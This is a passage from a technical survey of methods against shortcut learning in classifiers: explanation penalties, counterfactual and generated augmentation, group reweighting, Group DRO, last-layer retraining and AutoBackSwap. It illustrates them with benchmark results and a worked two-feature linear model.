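Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) compared the 2017 penalty with added counterexamples in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*. They made the counterexamples by copying training images and putting random values in the masked region, and they kept the originals in the training set. When every image had a correct mask, the two methods performed about equally well. On Decoy-MNIST, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 98.8% with the penalty and to 98.9% with the counterexamples. On a version with pictures of clothing, it rose from 58.3% to 89.4% with the penalty and to 87.7% with the counterexamples.

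The explanation penalty helped more than counterexamples when each mask covered only the top half of the gray swatch. On Decoy-MNIST, the penalty still gained 19.6 points, while counterexamples gained only 6.7. On the clothing version, the gains were 24.2 and 3.4 points, respectively. Counterexamples helped less because the bottom half of the swatch still identified the class in every original and every copy, so the training data remained perfectly confounded.

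The penalty's success is more surprising, because in a linear model, penalizing half of the shortcut pixels would only move the weight to the other half. The penalty plausibly works here because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so training it to ignore the shade in one half also reduces its response to the shade in the other half. If so, a network without shared filters might not benefit.

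The penalty also needed only a few dozen masks on these datasets, while the counterexamples required considerably more. In the two-feature model, the originals can outweigh the copies. With one copy with a random shortcut for every 99 originals, $\rho$ is 0.99 and the shortcut keeps a weight of 0.92. The model does better than chance on reversed examples only with more than about 13 copies per 100 originals.

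If a fraction $q$ of the examples have masks, the penalty adds $q\lambda b^2$ to the loss, so the developer can offset a small $q$ by raising $\lambda$. Giving the edited copies more weight would have a similar effect. So would making several copies from each mask, which Friedrich and colleagues mention as an option. The difference in the number of masks is therefore partly due to weighting.

### When edits need fewer examples than reweighting

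Reweighting the existing data can also make the shortcut independent of the label. An example with label $y$ and shortcut value $c$ then gets the weight

$$w=\frac{P(y)\,P(c)}{P(y,c)}.$$

Rare combinations get large weights, so the result depends heavily on a few examples. Counterfactual augmentation can use every example with every shortcut value. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, write this loss for $N$ examples and $K$ shortcut values as

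$$\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\ell\big(f(x_i(c)),\,y_i\big),$$

where $x_i(c)$ is example $i$ edited to have shortcut value $c$. With two values, this is the row above in which each original gets one reversed copy.

Exact edits and reweighting give different upper bounds on the error when the shortcut and the label are independent. With exact edits, the statistical part of the bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of examples. With reweighting, it shrinks as $\sqrt{d/N}$, ignoring constants and a smaller term, where $d$ is the average squared weight. Reweighting therefore needs $d$ times as many examples to reach the same bound. With two equally common labels and two equally common shortcut values, $d=1/(4r(1-r))$, where $r$ is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label.

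| Shortcut agrees with the label | Counterexamples per 1,000 | Examples needed relative to exact edits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 1 |
| 90% | 100 | 2.8 |
| 95% | 50 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 10 | 25 |
| 100% | 0 | no number is enough |

(The paper prints the formula for $d$ with the two distributions exchanged. In that form, $d$ never exceeds 2 in this example, even under perfect confounding.)

The bound for augmentation includes the distance between the edited examples and real examples with the same shortcut value, averaged over the values, and this distance doesn't shrink as $N$ grows. The proof also leaves a term for the best classifier's error, which, contrary to the main text's claim, doesn't vanish with perfect edits. Both results are upper bounds for a fixed classifier, so they suggest an advantage without proving that one trained model will beat another.

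Feder and colleagues simulated the trade-off using data with eight shortcut values and edits that moved the shortcut only part of the way to its new value. With 600 training examples, reweighting was better only when the edits were badly incomplete. Under strong correlation and with more data, augmentation leveled off while reweighting kept improving, eventually overtaking augmentation with edits that moved the shortcut about 20% of the way. Augmentation still gave the best result. With 1,999 examples and edits that moved the shortcut about 30% of the way, its accuracy reached 84.9%, compared with 93.4% for a classifier trained on the core features alone.

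Their experiments on real text gave similar results. In one, the label was a restaurant rating and the shortcut was whether the review mentioned the food. GPT-4 rewrote reviews in the style of matched reviews that had the same ratings but differed in whether they mentioned the food. When the correlation between rating and shortcut changed at test time, accuracy was 64% without correction, 68% with reweighting and 75% with the rewrites. Some of this advantage may come from having more training data, because the method added 2,537 rewrites to 1,000 originals. Rewriting reviews to match randomly chosen ones added 1,000 examples and lowered accuracy to 62%.

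In clinical notes, the shortcut was the writing style of the doctor or nurse. Feder and colleagues trained models on one hospital's records and tested them on records from elsewhere. For recognizing medical conditions, they shifted the notes' numerical representations instead of rewriting the text, using the changes observed in similar patients who had switched caregivers. This raised precision by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8 over the uncorrected model. Group DRO and reweighting also helped, but less. On another task, finding personal details left in the notes, the F1 score (combining precision and recall) was 66.9 without correction, 70.0 with reweighting and 71.9 with augmentation.

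### How faulty edits mislead the model

An edit can change more than the shortcut. Feder and colleagues give the example of a doctor who mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it. A language model that rewrites another patient's record in this doctor's style may insert false blood pressure values, because it treats a fact about the doctor's patients as part of the style. The edited note keeps its original label but contains false medical evidence. Giving the language model the patient's real measurements reduces this risk.

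An edit can also leave the shortcut in place. Friedrich and colleagues list the option of replacing the marked region with the same region from another example of the same class. In Decoy-MNIST, the replacement swatch would have the same shade and still identify the digit. To remove the shortcut, the replacement regions must come from examples of all classes.

Edits that change the label carry a different risk, because they may change only some of the core features. Suppose there are two core features and one shortcut, and an editor reverses the first core feature and the label. In the combined data, the second core feature agrees with the label in the originals and disagrees in the copies, as the shortcut does, so a linear model gives zero weight to both the second core feature and the shortcut. If the edited feature has noise variance 4 and the unedited one 0.25, the model is right 69%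 of the time, but a model using only the unedited feature would be right 97.7% of the time.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) proves that training on such incomplete edits can do worse than no augmentation and finds the same problem in real edited text. Human editors tend to make the smallest change that flips the label, often using the same few patterns. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) calls the resulting narrow focus "myopia" and adds two training constraints to counter it.

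In text, it may also be unclear which changes count as part of the shortcut. An editor who moves a text from the United States to another country could change only the spelling, or the subject matter too. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out that the right choice depends on whether location influences what people write about. If each editor decides by intuition, it is hard to say what the trained model will be robust to. An explanation penalty avoids faulty content, but its mask requires the same decision about what to ignore.

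### Generated counterfactuals in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods use image generators to make the edits. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) proposes counterfactual knowledge distillation, which starts from a trained classifier. A diffusion model changes each image until the classifier's prediction flips. A human or automatic teacher then checks whether the core feature has changed. If it hasn't, the classifier must have responded to something else, and the changed image is added to the training data with its original label. The method then retrains the classifier and repeats the process.

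In the two-feature model, this procedure finds the right edit without anyone naming the shortcut or drawing a mask, although the teacher must recognize the core feature. The ERM model uses only $s$, so flipping its prediction means reversing $s$. The teacher keeps the label, which gives the reversed copy that removes the shortcut. Researchers can also choose between models by the share of generated changes that the teacher accepts, which avoids relying on confounded validation data.

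Bender and colleagues compared the method with RR-ClArC, a gradient penalty on the direction that represents the shortcut in the network's internal features. The first four datasets had 1,000 training images each and a shortcut strength of 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task (shortcut) | ERM | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | Counterfactual knowledge distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square brightness | 51.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
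| Smiling (copyright tag) | 51.3% | 56.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair (sex) | 72.7% | 73.0% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue images (hospital) | 55.3% | 72.6% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Stage of rat ovarian follicles (follicle size) | 65.9% | 79.2% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

(The figures are average accuracy over the four groups, not worst-group accuracy.)

Bender and colleagues' method did best on four of the five tasks, and the explanation penalty did best on the cancer images. They consider the comparison unfavorable to their method because the other methods received perfect group labels. But in most experiments the teacher was a second network trained on data without the artificial shortcut, and a developer who had such a network could use it instead. Bender and colleagues tested a human teacher and a mask-based teacher only on the square images, at a shortcut strength of 0.6. Both improved the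 classifier, though less than the network teacher did. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier's performance to chance.

The generator mattered as much as the teacher. With three older generators, accuracy on the cancer images was 55.3%, 50.8% and 48.4%, no better than ERM. On the square images, two of the three brought no improvement.

*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) changes only the background of each image. A segmentation model outlines the object, and a diffusion model generates four new backgrounds around it from text prompts. The network first learns to give similar internal features to two versions of the same object and different features to other objects. It then trains on the labels, initially with equal weight on all groups and later with Group DRO.

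On Waterbirds, two of the four prompts describe water and two describe land. With the original images included, 59% of the birds are on their usual background, down from 95% before augmentation. As in the two-feature model, the shortcut is much weaker but still present, so Group DRO has to correct the rest.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | MetaShift, worst group | NICO++, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
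| ERM | 70.8 ± 0.5% | 61.3 ± 3.4% | 74.9 ± 1.8% |
| Group DRO | 91.6 ± 1.3% | 67.1 ± 3.5% | 76.1 ± 1.5% |
| DFR | 92.3 ± 0.4% | 72.8 ± 0.6% | 87.3 ± 3.9% |
| Generative randomization | 92.5 ± 0.3% | 81.7 ± 2.2% | 87.4 ± 3.8% |

(DFR retrains only the last layer on data with balanced groups. MetaShift here means cats and dogs in different settings, and NICO++ means foxes and wolves.)

Generative randomization clearly beats DFR only on MetaShift, and DFR needs no generated images. Yadav and colleagues also trained on the Waterbirds images without the first stage. Worst-group accuracy was then 89.6%, lower than the 91.6% listed for Group DRO without generated images. Using one learning rate for all layers had a larger effect, reducing worst-group accuracy to 85.8%. The generated backgrounds therefore account for only part of the result, and Yadav and colleagues don't compare them with an explanation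 penalty.

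## Reweighting and group-robust training

If the training data already contain some counterexamples, a developer can give them more weight instead of creating new images. This can also break the link between the shortcut and the label.

### Five counterexamples in every hundred

Suppose the shortcut in the two-feature model has the wrong sign in 5% of the training examples, equally often for both labels. The average of $s$ times the label is then $\rho=0.9$. The formulas from the previous section hold for natural counterexamples as well as edited copies, so ERM gives

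$$a=\frac{1-0.81}{1.25-0.81}=0.43,\qquad b=\frac{0.25\times0.9}{1.25-0.81}=0.51.$$

For a counterexample labelled $+1$, the mean prediction is $0.43-0.51=-0.08$, which has the wrong sign. With Gaussian noise, the model correctly classifies about 36% of counterexamples and almost all other examples.

Giving each counterexample 19 times the weight of an ordinary example makes the total weights of the two kinds equal. This makes $\rho=0$, and the solution is $a=0.8$, $b=0$, the same as when the developer randomizes $s$ in every example. The model is then right 97.7% of the time in every group.

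Balancing raises the average squared error on data like the training set from 0.108 to 0.2. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves more generally that relying on a shortcut can reduce test loss as long as the test data contain the same correlation.

### Balancing and Group DRO

Two simple ways to balance groups are subsampling and reweighting. Subsampling keeps every image in the smallest group and an equal number, chosen at random, from each other group. Reweighting keeps all the images but draws from each group equally often. In Waterbirds, the smallest group has 56 images (waterbirds on land) and the largest has 3,498 (landbirds on land). Subsampling therefore keeps only 224 of the 4,795 training images, while reweighting shows the network each waterbird on land about 62 times as often as each landbird on land.

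Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, adjusts the weights during training. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimize the highest average loss of any group,

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$. Each group has a weight $q_g$, and the weights add up to 1. One training step works as follows:

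1. Draw a group at random, then an example from it, and compute the loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the model with the gradient of the loss, multiplied by the group's weight.

In the two-feature model, the ERM solution has an average loss of 1.21 on counterexamples and 0.05 on the rest. Suppose both groups start with a weight of 0.5, $\eta$ is 0.1, and the model stays fixed. After ten draws from each group, each with its group's average loss, the counterexamples have a weight of 0.76. Once the model can change, training settles at $a=0.8$, $b=0$, where both losses are 0.2. No other solution has a lower maximum loss. The maximum is always at least the mean of the two losses, $(1-a)^2+0.25a^2+b^2$, and that mean is lowest at this solution.

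Group DRO and balancing give the same result here because the two kinds of example are equally hard once the model ignores the shortcut. When some groups are harder, Group DRO gives them more weight. Sagawa and colleagues prove that for convex losses, the Group DRO solution also minimizes the average loss under some fixed set of weights, but this can fail for the nonconvex losses of neural networks. In their counterexample, with two data points and one parameter, a compromise value of the parameter has a worst loss of 0.6, while minimizing the average loss under any fixed weights gives a value with a worst loss of 1.0.

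### Why the weights can lose their effect

If a network fits every training example perfectly, its weighted loss is zero whatever the weights are. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports that weights mattered early in training, but their effect faded. For most of the ratios tested, which ran up to 256 to 1, the result was eventually indistinguishable from unweighted training. An L2 penalty on the network's parameters (weight decay) restored some of the effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off units, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeats the experiments and reaches the same conclusion. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of it.

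A small addition to the two-feature model shows how this happens. Give each training example its own extra input, which is 1 for that example and 0 for every other, with a learned weight $u_i$. These inputs let the model memorize. Let $r_i=y_i-ac_i-bs_i$ be the error without the extra input, $w_i$ the weight on the example, and $\lambda$ the strength of the L2 penalty. Training minimizes

$$\sum_i w_i(r_i-u_i)^2+\lambda\Big(a^2+b^2+\sum_i u_i^2\Big).$$

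For any $a$ and $b$, the best choice is $u_i=w_ir_i/(w_i+\lambda)$. Substituting it leaves

$$\sum_i\frac{\lambda w_i}{\lambda+w_i}\,r_i^2+\lambda(a^2+b^2),$$

and the last term is negligible if the training set is large. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, the factor in front of $r_i^2$ is close to $\lambda$ for every example, whatever its weight. The model then chooses $a$ and $b$ as ERM would and memorizes the remaining errors. When $\lambda$ is large, the factor approaches $w_i$. The table shows what happens when the developer gives each counterexample a weight of 19.

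| L2 penalty λ | Effective weight of a counterexample | Core weight a | Shortcut weight b | New counterexamples classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 36% |
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 78% |
| 10 | 7.2 | 0.76 | 0.11 | 96% |
| 100 | 16.1 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 97.5% |
| Very large, with a larger training set | 19 | 0.80 | 0 | 97.7% |

Subsampling doesn't depend on the penalty in this way. With equal numbers of both kinds of example, even the unpenalized model learns $a=0.8$, $b=0$. This fits the finding of Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, that subsampling the majority worked in networks large enough to memorize the data, whereas upweighting the minority failed. They attribute the failure to such models' tendency to memorize as few examples as possible. When the shortcut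 has few exceptions, a model that uses it has only those few to memorize.

Group DRO has the same weakness, since a network that fits every training example has zero training loss in every group. The 2019 experiments show how much regularization it needs. Besides Waterbirds, they used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the label is blond or dark hair and the shortcut is the person's sex. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men.

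| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

(The figures are worst-group test accuracy.)

The strong penalty was 10,000 times the usual one on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. This regularization made ERM worse because a network that can no longer memorize the exceptions fits the majority at their expense. It helped Group DRO, which prevents this. Sagawa and colleagues write that Group DRO brought no improvement under standard settings, but their Waterbirds figures show a gain of 17 points.

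### How simple balancing compares

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared subsampling and reweighting with Group DRO. They tried 50 random hyperparameter settings for each method on each dataset and ran each setting five times. Two of the datasets are text. In MultiNLI, the model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and the shortcut is a negation word. In CivilComments, the model decides whether an online comment is toxic, and the shortcut is a mention of a demographic group.

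| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Group reweighting | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Group subsampling | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO is clearly better than data balancing only on MultiNLI. Negation words appear in 7% of its training examples, so the shortcut is mild, and Idrissi and colleagues suggest that full balancing does more harm than good there. Subsampling MultiNLI discards about 96% of the data. On the other datasets, a similar loss of data did little harm, and an epoch with subsampling took a median of 5 minutes, compared with 39 for Group DRO.

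Subsampling also depended least on regularization. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularization, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighting, 10.3 for Group DRO and 1.5 for subsampling, which is consistent with the small model above. They add that reweighting with early stopping resembles subsampling, because training stops before it has used all the majority images. They report that training on CelebA covers 44% of these images after three epochs, but their formula gives 44% after one epoch and about 83% after three.

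Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, again find plain resampling close to Group DRO, within 2 points on all four of their image datasets. Their method, SCER, adds a penalty to the worst-group loss. To compute it, SCER averages the network's internal features for each group. The difference between the averages for different shortcut values within a class gives the shortcut direction, and the difference between classes at the same shortcut value gives the core direction. The penalty increases as the classifier relies more on the shortcut direction and decreases as it relies more on the core direction.

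SCER scored 91.2% on Waterbirds, compared with 78.6% for Group DRO, but the latter is far below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues obtained for Group DRO with tuned regularization. SCER's lead over the best competing method on each dataset was at most about 1 point, and on CelebA the two tied.

### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains a network with ordinary ERM, then freezes every layer but the last and retrains that one from scratch on balanced data. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) take the balanced data from the validation set. They keep every example in the smallest group, subsample the other groups to the same size, and fit a logistic regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. They repeat this with ten random subsets and average the results.

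DFR relies on ERM networks learning the core feature even when they underweight it. A network trained on the usual Waterbirds images had 73.8% worst-group accuracy, but it reached 93.7% on birds against a plain gray background, almost the same as a network trained on balanced data (94.7%). DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which may have supplied many of the bird features.

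In the two-feature model, DFR finds $a=0.8$, $b=0$ if the frozen layers pass on $c$ and $s$ separately. If they pass on only the combination $0.43c+0.51s$, the new layer can only rescale this combination, not separate the two features, and the model still misclassifies 64% of counterexamples. Real networks can fall between these cases. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested DFR on medical data and found that it could improve performance on the worst group but remained susceptible to shortcuts.

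The balanced data should be new to the network. A network that has memorized its training counterexamples may represent them in ways that don't carry over to new ones, and Kirichenko and colleagues got significantly worse results when they reused training images. DFR therefore gets extra counterexamples from the validation set, which Group DRO uses only for tuning. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) needs no extra data because it splits the training set, using one part to train the features and the other to retrain the last layer.

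Freezing the network also leaves the shortcut in its features, and Group DRO may leave it there too, even though it trains every layer. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) froze a CelebA network trained with Group DRO and fitted a new last layer on the original, unbalanced data. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.3% to 40.7%, about the same as for an ERM network under the same test (40.0%). A separate classifier predicted the person's sex from the frozen features with 92.5% accuracy. Deng and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that the original last layer used sex. But a developer who later fine-tunes such a network on unbalanced data could lose the protection against the shortcut. Adding a penalty that pulls together the average features of men and women with the same hair color raised worst-group accuracy with the new last layer from 40.7% to 64.1%.

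### Using a first model's errors when group labels are missing

Without group labels, a developer can use an ERM model's mistakes to guess which images are counterexamples. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train a first model for a limited number of epochs and collect the training images it misclassifies. They then train a second model on data in which each of those images appears $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times and every other image once. The first model's training has to stop early, because a model that memorizes the training set makes no errors on it and leaves no images to upweight.

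In the two-feature model with 5% counterexamples, the first model's errors are almost all counterexamples. Repeating each error 12 times brings the shortcut weight to about zero. Repeating each error 50 times lowers the weight to $-0.18$, so the shortcut counts as evidence against the label it usually accompanies.

On Waterbirds, the errors included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19% of the error set. Many of the other errors were waterbirds on water, probably because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing the waterbirds on water reduced worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Swapping each error for a random image from the same group had almost no effect (86.0%), so the method seems to work by roughly balancing the groups rather than by finding especially informative images.

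Upweighting misclassified training examples still requires some group labels for tuning. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.5%. It was 86.9% with group labels on 119 validation images and 76.0% with half as many. Idrissi and colleagues found a similar dependence for every method they tested, with average drops of 10 to 24 points in worst-group accuracy when the validation set had no group labels. In their experiments, upweighting errors averaged 74.1% across the four datasets, barely above carefully tuned ERM. Balancing only the classes, which needs no group labels in training, averaged 76.2%.

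### Scarce groups and several shortcuts

Reweighting increases the influence of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, but it doesn't add new ones. In a Group DRO network with a strong L2 penalty, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 point below for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group and $C$ is a constant that the developer tunes. At $C=2$, their best setting on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the group of 56 and 0.03 for the group of 3,498, so training has to push the small group's loss lower. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

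Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, address the possibility that a small group's images don't represent that group well. Their method minimizes the worst loss over all groups and over shifts within each group. A shift can move an image's features, just before the last layer, by up to $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, so the limit for the group of 56 is about eight times the limit for the group of 3,498. With a linear last layer and two classes, such a shift can lower the correct class's score, relative to the other's, by at most the limit times the length of the layer's weight vector. Small groups must therefore clear the decision boundary by a wider margin.

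Jo and colleagues report that their hierarchical method stays accurate when a minority group's images differ between training and testing, while the accuracy of earlier methods drops sharply. The advantage is small on the ordinary CelebA benchmark, where Deng and colleagues list published scores of 90.4% for the hierarchical method and 89.3% for Group DRO.

Each additional shortcut leaves fewer examples in the rarest groups. With two labels and $k$ shortcuts that each take two values, there are $2^{k+1}$ groups. If each shortcut independently points to the wrong label in 5% of 4,795 images, about 240 images would be counterexamples to a given shortcut, about 12 to two shortcuts at once, and fewer than one to three. CivilComments has eight demographic attributes, which would make 512 groups. Liu and colleagues instead ran Group DRO with four groups, defined by the label and whether a comment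 mentioned any of the eight attributes.

Deng and colleagues' experiments on CelebA include a task with one shortcut (sex) and a task with two (sex and age).

| Method | One shortcut, worst group | Two shortcuts, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.9% | 40.3% |
| Upweighting a first model's errors | 81.1% | 62.7% |
| DFR | 80.6% | 73.9% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 55.7% |

The drop for Group DRO is large, but the two results are not directly comparable. The second task is to predict smiling instead of hair color, and Deng and colleagues selected its models by average accuracy, which Idrissi and colleagues found reduces the performance of all these methods.

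In a linear model, it is enough to make each shortcut separately independent of the label, which takes far fewer images than balancing every combination. A deep network could still learn a combination of shortcuts, such as whether two of them agree, that predicts the label even when neither does on its own.

### One label per image or one region per image

Assigning a group label takes less work than drawing a mask, and group labels also work for shortcuts that have no clear location, such as the source hospital or a person's sex. For a removable object like a patch, a mask also supplies the group label, since an empty mask means the patch is absent. A developer who has already drawn masks can balance groups without more annotation, but group labels can't be turned into masks.

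The methods also need different numbers of annotations. Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, DFR needs them only for the data used to retrain the last layer, and upweighting errors needs them only for tuning. An explanation penalty can also work with partial annotation. In the Decoy-MNIST experiments, a few dozen masks were enough.

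## Training data with no counterexamples

Reweighting needs at least a few counterexamples, and under perfect confounding there are none.

### Why weights can't fill an empty group

In the two-feature model under perfect confounding, $s=y$ in every training example. If the developer gives example $i$ the weight $w_i$, training minimizes

$$\sum_i w_i\big[(1-a-b)\,y_i-a\,\varepsilon_i\big]^2 .$$

Every bracket is zero at $a=0$, $b=1$, so this solution has zero loss for any weights. It is also the only solution with zero loss, unless the developer discards almost all the data.

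The balancing formula from earlier, $P(y)P(c)/P(y,c)$, divides by zero for the missing combinations. Subsampling every group to the size of the smallest leaves no data, and Group DRO can't average a loss over a group with no images. A developer can drop the empty groups, but the two that remain are just the two classes. Strong regularization, which Group DRO needed in the previous section, doesn't help either. With an L2 penalty of strength $\mu$ on both weights, the solution has $a/b=\mu/(\mu+0.25)$, so the shortcut always gets the larger weight, and the model gets most reversed examples wrong.

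Even a few counterexamples make a large difference. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tests a reweighting method on handwritten digits whose color is the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was 98.4% when counterexamples made up 20% of the training data and still 95.1% when they made up 1%.

When the training data contain no counterexamples, they don't determine the task. Photographs of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land would have the same labels whether the task was to classify birds or habitats. In the habitat task, the bird is the shortcut. Group labels don't help, because the shortcut value repeats the class label. A mask over the background shows that the developer wants a bird classifier. In the two-feature model, a mask on $s$ lets a gradient penalty or random replacement shift weight from the shortcut to the core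 feature. If the annotator marked $c$ by mistake, the penalty would leave all the weight on the shortcut ($a=0$, $b=1$).

An explanation penalty that uses group labels instead of a mask can fail here. RR-ClArC, the penalty on a direction in the network's internal features, has to estimate that direction from examples. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give one estimate as

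$$v=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(h,q)}{\mathrm{var}(q)},$$

where $h$ is the vector of internal features and $q$ is 1 if the shortcut is present and 0 otherwise. The calculation uses images from a single class, so that $v$ doesn't pick up the core feature as well. Under perfect confounding, $q$ is constant within each class and the formula becomes 0/0. Using both classes avoids this but mixes the two features. In the two-feature model, $v$ then points equally along $c$ and $s$, and the penalty is proportional to $(a+b)^2$. It shrinks $b$ but leaves $a$ at zero.

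Delzer and Bender conclude that counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender helped develop, is the only method in their comparison that works when the counterexample groups are empty. Its teacher recognizes the core feature, which provides the information missing from the training data. A developer could also make the concept penalty usable by estimating the concept direction from other images, such as copies of the same photographs with and without a pasted patch.

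### When only one group is missing

ISIC is a milder case, with images in three of the four groups. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) uses a similar example, in which the training data contain every Waterbirds group except waterbirds on land, which appear only in the test set.

Three groups can be enough for a simple model. If the two-feature model has an added constant term and trains on equal numbers of examples from three groups, two with label $-1$ and one with label $+1$, it classifies about 89% of the missing group correctly. The two groups with the same label show how the output should behave when only the shortcut changes, and an additive model has to apply the same shortcut effect to the other label.

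A deep network can learn a different shortcut effect for each class, and the standard ISIC classifier failed on most malignant images with pasted patches. Reweighting can't create the malignant images with patches that the training data lacks. It can make the patch independent of the diagnosis while keeping both classes only by giving every patched image zero weight, and the network then never learns how to treat a patch.

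### How AutoBackSwap builds the missing groups

AutoBackSwap, the method of Roder and Schweighofer, uses a small number of rough masks to make the shortcut independent of the label in the whole training set. On Waterbirds it works as follows:

1. An annotator divides 287 training images, about 6% of the total, into a 16×16 grid and marks the squares that contain part of the bird. This took one person a little over four hours.
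2. A small network, the detector, learns from these grids to estimate how likely each square is to contain part of the bird. It then processes every training image.
3. The program cuts out each bird and clears it from its old background, using a tighter outline for the cut-out than for the clearing.
4. An inpainting network fills the hole, which leaves a complete background without a bird.
5. For each new training image, the program draws a bird at random, then a class at random, then a background from an image of that class. It rotates, resizes and shifts the bird, pastes it onto the background, and keeps the bird's label.

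The classifier trains only on these composites. In the two-feature model, this corresponds to replacing every example's shortcut value with a random one, which gives $b=0$. The deployed classifier takes ordinary photographs and doesn't need the detector.

Step 5 draws a class because the method doesn't assume that the backgrounds are labeled. When the shortcut is strong, the original bird's class predicts its background well. How the background is drawn hardly matters as long as it doesn't depend on the new bird. With the counterexample groups removed, drawing uniformly from all backgrounds gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.7%, compared with 92.2% for drawing a class first. Uniform drawing produces mostly land backgrounds, but in the same proportion for both kinds of bird.

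The masks can be somewhat rough. Grids finer than 16×16 improved worst-group accuracy only slightly, and only when enough images had labels. Coarser 8×8 and 4×4 grids lowered it substantially, regardless of how many images had labels.

### Results with the counterexample groups removed

Roder and Schweighofer trained models with each method on the usual Waterbirds data and again after removing the 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. These 240 images are 5% of the training set. The test set contained all four groups both times.

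| Method | Counterexamples present | Counterexamples removed | Counterexamples removed, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 33.4% | 21.4% |
| ERM with heavy augmentation | 74.3% | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% | 20.4% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% | 20.9% |
| Chang and colleagues' edits | 85.7% | 79.1% | 45.5% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% | 89.8% |

(The figures are worst-group accuracy averaged over five runs. The first two columns use ResNet-50.)

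Removing the 240 counterexample images took DFR from nearly matching AutoBackSwap to being the worst method in the ResNet-50 column. The most likely reason is that balancing the two remaining groups only balances the classes, so retraining the last layer does not discourage it from using the background. Group DRO also fell below ERM, while AutoBackSwap lost less than a point.

Heavy augmentation, which mixes and recolors whole images without a mask, did worse than ordinary training (ERM). Its validation accuracy was similar, so underfitting doesn't explain the result. Roder and Schweighofer suspect that the augmentation reinforces the reliance on backgrounds.

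The edits of Chang and colleagues also work without counterexamples, and in this test they used exact outlines of every bird. Their lower accuracy may come from keeping the original images, in which the background still predicts the label. In the two-feature model, keeping the originals leaves some weight on the shortcut. The accuracy gap is much larger with the ViT, but Roder and Schweighofer used a general rule to adapt every method's ResNet settings to the ViT instead of retuning them, so the ViT results are weaker evidence about the methods.

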